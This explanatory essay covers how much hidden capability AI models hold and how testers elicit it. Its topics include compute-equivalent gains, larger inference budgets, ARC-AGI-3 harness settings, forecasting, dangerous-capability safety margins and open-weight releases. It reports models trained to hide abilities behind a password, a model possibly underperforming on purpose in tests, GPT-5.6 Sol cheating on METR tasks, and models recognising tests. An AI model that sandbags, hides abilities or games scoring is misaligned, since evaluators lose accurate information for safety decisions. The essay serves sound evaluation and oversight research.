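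METR's best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The model also proposed eight actions at each step, and the scaffold picked the one scored highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings. These changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be from about zero to 16. METR took the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has had competent training, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

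The post-training figure is probably too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also left out some kinds of task on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded, and leaving them out tends to exaggerate differences. The scaffold figure may be too low, because METR didn't have GPT-4's weights and could tune it only through OpenAI's service. Scaffolds can also hurt performance. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

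### Gains measured in training compute

A 26-point gain on METR's tasks isn't directly comparable to a 26-point gain on school mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and a better prompt or a new tool raises its score to p*. If a model without that help would need training compute C′ to score p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

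Take a test on which the score rises by 5 points each time training compute grows tenfold. A prompt that adds 5 points is then worth a factor of 10, and one that adds 10 points is worth a factor of 100. More generally, if the score rises by b points per tenfold increase, an enhancement that adds Δ points is worth

10^(Δ/b)

On a test where b is 20, the same 5 points are worth a factor of 10^(5/20), or about 1.8. A large factor can therefore come from a very good enhancement or from a test on which extra training compute barely helps. If b is close to zero, the factor is enormous and useless for forecasting.

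Davidson and colleagues drew on published results and ran no new experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on how much extra compute the enhancement was worth. For example, showing worked examples to Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM raised its GSM8K score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which gives a factor of about 9. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each.

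| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, tuned to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible programs | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
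| Choosing solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, although a few methods made each answer far more expensive to produce. That expense matters little to someone who needs one very good answer, but it adds up for a company answering millions of questions a day.

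InstructGPT had the largest factor, over 3,900 for following instructions, but showed no gain on many standard language tests. A single factor would hide the difference between giving answers that people preferred and being able to solve problems.

Some of the estimates are too high. The largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, so switching to it from a smaller PaLM improved scores less than it should have, which makes chain of thought look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues got smaller factors using data from other models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests where their method does best.

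METR's results can be roughly converted into the same unit, a multiple of training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If that increase added about 26 points on METR's tasks, OpenAI's post-training was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10, and the 8 points from METR's scaffolds were equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(8/26), or about 2. The margin of error for the scaffolds runs from no gain to a factor of about 4. The conversion is rough because the two models also differed in data and design, and METR had put less work into its GPT-3.5 agents.

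### Why the factors cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the compute factors for two methods often overstates their combined gain, because the methods often fix some of the same mistakes. For example, multiplying a factor of 9 for prompting by 26 for choosing solutions gives a 234-fold rise in compute. Under the formula above, multiplying factors is the same as adding points, so two factors of 10 would add 5 points each. But suppose a model fails 60 of 100 problems. A better prompt fixes 5 of them, and taking the most common of many answers also fixes 5, but 4 of these are the same problems. Using both methods gains 6 points, not 10. On a test that rises 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to a factor of 10^(6/5), or about 16, instead of 100.

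Gains from several techniques can add up unevenly, as they did in AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. Its developers applied six techniques in turn to a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined compute-equivalent gain at about 6. By comparison, six techniques each worth a factor of 5 would give a combined gain of more than 15,000 if the factors multiplied.

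Factors also change with model size. Chain of thought greatly helped the largest models of 2022 but did nothing for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single factor with a function f(C), where a new training method needs compute C/f(C) to match an old one using C. Suppose f is 2 for this year's models, 4 for next year's larger ones and 8 for even larger ones the year after. A forecaster who measured the method each year on the newest models would conclude that researchers kept improving it, although nobody had changed it.

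A third difficulty is that the factors come from different tests. A calculator may be worth a factor of 20 in arithmetic and a web browser a factor of 13 in answering factual questions, but no single task gains a factor of 260 from both. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as enhancements are combined, but they had too little data to measure by how much, because few studies report results for the same enhancements both separately and together.

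### Larger budgets in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, letting a model use more computation while answering has become one of the main ways to get better results without changing the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this effect for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They allowed far more tokens than usual, had the models summarise earlier work when the text grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

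The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget from its usual level, or the top of its usual range, to the larger one. The last column is that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Test | Usual tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
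| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget rose by only a little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was almost as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

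The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Most people who ask a hard question have no software to tell the model whether each answer is correct. Without that feedback, models gained 8.3 points from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 15.5 points with it.

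The most important finding for forecasting is that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. Suppose an old model scores 20 with a small budget and 25 with a large one, while a new model scores 30 and 45. The improvement is 10 points at the small budget and 20 at the large one.

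A gain can also be expressed as time instead of compute, which is often more useful in a forecast. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently models use experiments to make progress on AI research tasks. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, equal to 1.4 months of progress on the trend across models. It also raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, or from a loss of about three weeks to a gain of more than three months on the same trend. The factor refers to compute used for experiments, so it can't be compared directly with a factor from Davidson and colleagues.

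### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on it, though the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of this to the test software. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and older material summarised instead of dropped. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output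 tokens.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, replied that official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of score. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model at several levels of reasoning effort, and this table includes three of those levels.

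| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapted setup also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to its score, but more than tripled the score on the standard setup, presumably because it made up for information the model kept losing.

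The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. ARC Prize lists it at 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this result depended on the adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Changing the setup added about 30 points, while moving from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added fewer than 8 on the standard setup.

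The standard setup tests how well a model does with only the notes it chooses to keep, and gives every company's model the same interface. The adapted setup is closer to how people use the models, since OpenAI already keeps reasoning and summarises long conversations in ChatGPT and Codex. The 30-point difference therefore reflects ability that was already in daily use but that the standard test didn't bring out, rather than an overhang in the sense of ability that users were missing.

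Forecasters can misjudge progress if they compare scores from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. Compared with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, that score suggests a rise of 92 points in two months. On the standard setup the rise was 55 points, which is still remarkable, and the other 37 came from changing the software around the model.

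### How far ChatGPT should have moved forecasts

How much ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have changed a person's forecast depended on what they already knew. OpenAI's employees already had GPT-4, so they learned about demand from the release but nothing about ability. Developers who had worked hard on prompts for text-davinci-002 were in much the same position. Someone who had last tried the GPT-3 of 2020 learned a great deal about both demand and ability.

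News about demand for AI affects forecasts of its ability only indirectly, by attracting investment that speeds up research. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

AI researchers' forecasts moved much further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares surveys of them that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. In the first, the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the second, that date was 2047. It had moved by only one year between the surveys of 2016 and 2022. Sixteen weeks is about 2% of the thirteen-year change, so extra investment of the size Habryka had in mind can explain hardly any of it.

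The researchers had also seen GPT-4 and its competitors by then, so the shift can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. Their answers were very sensitive to wording. On a separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, but in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart, five times the shift that attracted attention.

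Discovering an ability that a model already had can justify moving a forecast by many years. Suppose a forecaster measures progress on a scale where 100 is the goal, and believes that AI has gone from 0 to 20 in four years. At 5 points a year, reaching the goal will take another 16 years. Then a better prompt shows that today's model is really at 30. If the model of four years ago was truly at 0, progress has been 7.5 points a year and the goal is about 9 years away, nearly seven years sooner than forecast. If the old model also had 10 points that nobody had noticed, progress is still 5 points a year and the goal is 14 years away, two years sooner than forecast.

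ChatGPT alone couldn't show how much of its ability was already in the GPT-3 of 2020, because hardly anybody went back to that model with the same effort. Results were mixed in the tests researchers did run, where the 2020 model had unnoticed skill at arithmetic but did no better than guessing on MNLI. A well-informed forecaster should have concluded that progress had been faster than the public record suggested, but by less than the full difference between old GPT-3 answers and ChatGPT's.

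Later forecasts tended to be too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that professional-level "superforecasters" and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 was 32%, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were earning $100 billion a year by July.

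The first of those misses concerns ability and the second concerns demand, and a forecaster could easily have got one right and the other wrong. The FrontierMath score could also depend on elicitation. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a tenfold larger token budget added about 12 points, so a forecaster had to predict how many tokens testers would use as well as how good the models would be. But one such increase is too small to explain a gap of 62 points.

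### Counting each gain once

Forecasters who know about the capability overhang sometimes count it twice by adding it to a trend that already includes it. Suppose the best published score on a test has risen by 10 points a year, 6 from new base models and 4 from better post-training, prompts and scaffolds. Extending the trend for three years gives a gain of 30 points. Adding another 4 points a year for the overhang gives 42, but the 10 points a year already included those 4.

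*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a growth rate of 25 times a year before post-training enhancements, then notes that a reported threefold annual gain from these would raise the rate to 75 times. Multiplying the two is correct only if the factor of 25 includes no post-training gains and the threefold gain roughly holds for the tasks and models in question. If the threefold gain was measured on products that also had new base models, multiplying would count some of the same progress twice.

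It makes sense to add latent capability to a trend when there is reason to expect people to bring it out faster than before. ARC-AGI-3 was such a case in July 2026, because OpenAI had shown that two settings would triple a score and ARC Prize could adopt them immediately. That gain could happen only once, so after ARC Prize began reporting the adapted setup, it would have made no sense to extend the jump into the following year, even if scores on the test could go above 100%.

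### Whether the overhang has shrunk since GPT-4

People who think the overhang has shrunk point out that developers now do most of the eliciting themselves, through reinforcement learning, which leaves less for users to find. The prompt "Let's think step by step" adds little to many newer models. In METR's experiment, most of the gain came from OpenAI's training and little from the scaffolds added afterwards. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose almost not at all when an already large budget was doubled, and developers train hardest for software engineering.

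The capability overhang may have grown because companies race to build the next model instead of studying the one they have, and each new model has more in it to find. In three years of learning to use GPT-4, people found methods that nobody could have named at its release, so our inability to name the next ones is weak evidence that there are none. Models may also be much better than they appear at work they have been trained for less, such as running a shop or using a web browser. The newest models also benefit more than older ones from very large budgets, which most users and many testers never provide.

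The two sides disagree partly because they assume different budgets for drawing out latent capability. If latent capability means what a sentence or a few examples can bring out, it has shrunk in mathematics and programming, where developers have trained it into the models' ordinary behaviour. If it includes whatever ten million tokens and a good way of checking answers can bring out, it has probably grown. On ARC-AGI-3, the difference between the two setups fell from 37 points for GPT-6 to 30 for GPT-6.2, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the adapted score had no room left to rise and any improvement in the standard score had to reduce the difference.

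A more direct test would apply today's best methods to the best models of a year ago and see how much of the year's progress that recovers. ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough version of this test over two months. With better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without those settings on a separate set of games that ARC Prize keeps partly private. The public games don't seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6's standard score on them was higher than its official score. Better settings therefore recovered a large part of the gain between the two models under standard settings, but not all of it.

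## Testing for dangerous capabilities that have not yet been brought out

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the worst that anyone could do with it, but a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of it. If a model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the successes are genuine, it can complete at least 30%, so the score is a lower bound on its ability. To conclude that a release is safe, the developer needs an upper bound, a level that nobody will exceed while the model is in use.

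A model can be far more capable than its test results suggest. A tester who gave text-davinci-002 the usual arithmetic prompts in the spring of 2022 would have reported that it failed most of the problems, but it solved most of them when one sentence was added to the prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have brought out latent capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

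Jack Clark applied this to misuse when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Willison quotes him as writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that the full range of plausible misuses was therefore also unknown. Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, but the argument applies equally to Anthropic's own models.

### Searching for a higher score

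METR (2024) gives an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting on its own, including how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities. Testers improve the prompts, scaffold and tuning on one set of tasks, then measure the model on a separate set, so that the score doesn't reflect practice on the test itself. They also read the records of failed attempts, because a failure caused by a crashed tool or ambiguous instructions shows little about what the model can do. They have done enough when another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score.

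This work matters because a low score is easy to get. Developers tune most models to be helpful assistants, not to work alone for hours, so a model usually does badly on METR's tasks until someone adapts it. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by making little effort to adapt the model, without cheating or even seeing the tasks.

METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. If such a team can't improve a model's performance much, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and later progress may make a difficult improvement easy. The work on task complexity showed that a few hundred well-chosen bytes can greatly raise a score, so an unsuccessful search can't prove that no better prompt exists.

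A method for finding hidden abilities can be tested on a model whose hidden ability is already known. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. When the ability was hidden most effectively, prompts failed on a programming task and only further training worked. This supports including light tuning in safety tests, though a deliberately hidden ability may be harder to find than one that nobody has thought to ask for.

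The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to make searches for hidden capabilities more consistent. In its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers start from a suitable baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They also record methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them and readers can tell how many prompts the testers tried before one succeeded.

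The institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. Someone with little expertise may be unable to write a good prompt or recognise a correct answer, while a well-funded group can run many copies of a model and check the copies' work. The upper bound on what a model can do therefore differs between these attackers, and a model may be safe in the hands of the first but not the second.

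Testers can also compare a model's scores at different token budgets. If it scores 20, 30 and 40 as the budget rises tenfold each time, 40 is plainly not its maximum. If it scores 20, 38 and 40, more tokens probably won't add much, although a better method still might.

METR recommended in 2024 that testers spend at least twice as much on computing as a person would cost for the same task. It saw little reason to go much further, because agents generally didn't make good use of larger budgets. But in the AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, newer models' scores on several benchmarks kept rising at budgets far above the usual ones, so testers using a budget that was generous in 2024 could now miss a good deal of what a model can do.

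The number of attempts an agent gets may also matter. METR averages success over repeated runs instead of counting a task as solved if any run succeeds, because its tasks are mostly routine steps that an agent would have to complete reliably in sequence. For a task where one success would be enough to cause a disaster, METR suggests giving the agent about ten times the resources.

A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which would make even a careful search misleading.

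### From the measured score to the decision

Since no search is exhaustive, evaluators can add a safety margin. If s is the measured score, m the margin and T the level at which the developer has promised extra precautions, the model passes only if

s + m < T

The companion report on GPT-4 from METR, then called ARC Evals, gives two reasons for the margin. The developer may keep improving the model before the next test, and malicious or reckless outsiders may steal the weights and improve it themselves. METR's scaffolds had added only 8 points to GPT-4's success rate, but the report warns that there may be more room for easy gains on dangerous tasks, because developers have done less to optimise models for them.

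METR's protocol expresses ability as a time horizon, based on how long the tasks take people. It groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. The success rates for the levels, written as fractions, add up to a total L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

The middle column below is one of METR's illustrative profiles. The last column is an invented estimate of what the same model could do after six more months of work on prompts, tools and tuning.

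| Time a person needs | Measured success | After later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 15–60 minutes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1–4 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4–16 hours | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Over 16 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Total, L | 3.34 | 3.84 |
| Horizon, H | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours |

Suppose the developer has promised not to release a model with a horizon of three hours or more without extra protection. The model's measured horizon is 1.7 hours, so it passes. It still passes with a margin of error of 0.2 on L, which puts the top of the range at 4^3.54 / 60, or about 2.3 hours. But the expected improvements add half a level, which doubles the measured horizon to 3.4 hours, so the model fails.

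The result depends mostly on the margin, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A margin of 0.3 levels instead of 0.5 would give 2.6 hours and a pass. METR proposed estimating margins from measured elicitation gains, such as those in its GPT-4 experiments, or from the compute-equivalent gains of known techniques. With either method, the evaluator has to assume that future improvements will resemble past ones.

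METR did not say what T should be. It said only, as a very cautious bound, that a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from the actions METR considered. Those actions included releasing the model and training a successor with up to four times the effective compute. Because the bound already allows for that successor, adding another margin for the same increase in compute would count it twice.

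Leading models passed a one-hour horizon long ago, and even their measured horizons are now hard to establish. In June 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when attempts in which the model cheated were counted as failures, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. METR now calculates horizons differently, so these figures don't fit into the formula above, but the 24-fold difference between the two estimates of the starting point is much larger than the doubling in the example.

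### What developers have committed to

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use up-to-date methods to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, and to be at least as good at eliciting capabilities as the people who might misuse the model. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the testing and for improvements made after it. The code does not set the size of the margin, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about the same model.

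Under the second version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, test results inform the decision that a model has reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", as METR (2025) quotes it. Using judgement lets the company account for weaknesses in a test that no formula anticipated, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company included a safety margin at all.

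Anthropic revised its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The threshold covers speed-ups that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed, so it works much like a safety margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

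Five days later, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A policy based only on measured performance would not have led to the same decision.

### When the weights cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can test it again in six months and restrict it if someone discovers a dangerous use, but it can't restrict copies of a model whose weights it has published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove refusals or to do harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or withdraw access.

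The margin therefore has to cover a much longer period. Suppose the model in the earlier example has a horizon of 1.7 hours, and better methods add a quarter of a level every six months. If the developer hosts the model and will test it again in six months, a margin of a quarter of a level is enough. That raises the horizon to 2.4 hours, and the model passes. If people will use an open version for two years, the margin has to be a whole level, which multiplies the horizon by four, to 6.8 hours, and the model fails. The methods may not keep improving at that rate, but the developer has to decide before finding out.

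To estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

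Testing a model that OpenAI has trained to bring out dangerous capabilities gives much better evidence than testing the model as released, because OpenAI had more expertise and better training methods than most attackers would. But the test's conclusion depends on where the threshold is. METR, which reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, describes o3 as close to the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but didn't share them, so outsiders can't calculate how far below them the model was.

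METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones, including requests to separate refusals from real inability and to show how scores changed with more computation. OpenAI showed the effect of more computation for one test. The review covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not cover what a group with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker could achieve. If a well-funded company retrained the model extensively and published the new version, others could build on that version. OpenAI's result is an upper estimate for a particular kind of attacker using the methods of 2025.

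It is reasonable to compare a model with existing open models to judge how much harm its release would add, since withholding it does little good if an equally capable one is already freely available. But if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise a lot without any single release seeming to matter.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws before publishing the model. This ability had grown steadily with more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement partly to security material in its general training data and partly to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open version, Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

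Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect is measurable. The table gives the results of an in-house test of exploiting real flaws, reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

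The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. Most of the hacking ability evidently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Like any score, the 81% is a lower bound. Moonshot allowed three attempts at each task, and an attacker could make more. Moonshot published the weights in November, so other people can also train the model further. The 90.5% version gives some idea of what they might recover, though they could exceed it. Removing material from training is still probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because an outsider has to supply what is missing rather than just undo the refusal training.

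Moonshot argued in its defence that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is weaker than OpenAI's, because companies that host closed models can watch for misuse and cut off customers. However, Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who wanted an open model for hacking may already have had a better one.

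### The cost of being too careful

A generous safety margin will sometimes lead developers to hold back a model that would have done no harm, and its benefits are then lost. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, for example by letting teams inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. A developer might reasonably object to giving up such benefits because of an improvement that nobody has made.

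The burden of a safety margin depends on how quickly models improve. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a margin that assumes a model can complete tasks twice as long as it managed in testing makes developers take precautions about seven months earlier. In a fast-moving industry, that is a long delay if the precaution is to withhold the model, but a fairly modest burden if it is better security.

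METR replies that crossing a cautious threshold should often lead first to better tests. The developer would pause, study the danger more closely, and take expensive precautions only if the concern remained. METR thought a month and less than $2 million was a reasonable limit for each round of its protocol, or about $20 million a year for a laboratory running ten rounds. Under this plan, the margin is used to determine when more testing is needed, and a harmless model that crosses the threshold is delayed by weeks.

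METR also recognized that a developer that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to design a replacement that it will pass. It proposes that independent experts, and where possible the public, examine any new test. The reply is therefore convincing for a hosted model under outside review, but much less so for a company that sets, runs and interprets its own tests. It also doesn't help much with open weights if the better test can measure only today's methods.

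### What METR could and could not rule out in 2026

Risk assessments can depend heavily on these bounds, as METR's October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's risk report shows. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

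Tests have trouble proving that a model's capabilities are limited. The risk report says the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but lists among its limitations that these might be stronger than Anthropic believes. It also says that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. If any of these is true, METR's main reason for agreeing is weaker.

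The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters more for later models than for July's, because methods that produce a low estimate whatever the actual risk would give no warning if the risk rose.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

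A month earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, and that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. Outside auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed method yet for checking an upper bound on a model's abilities.
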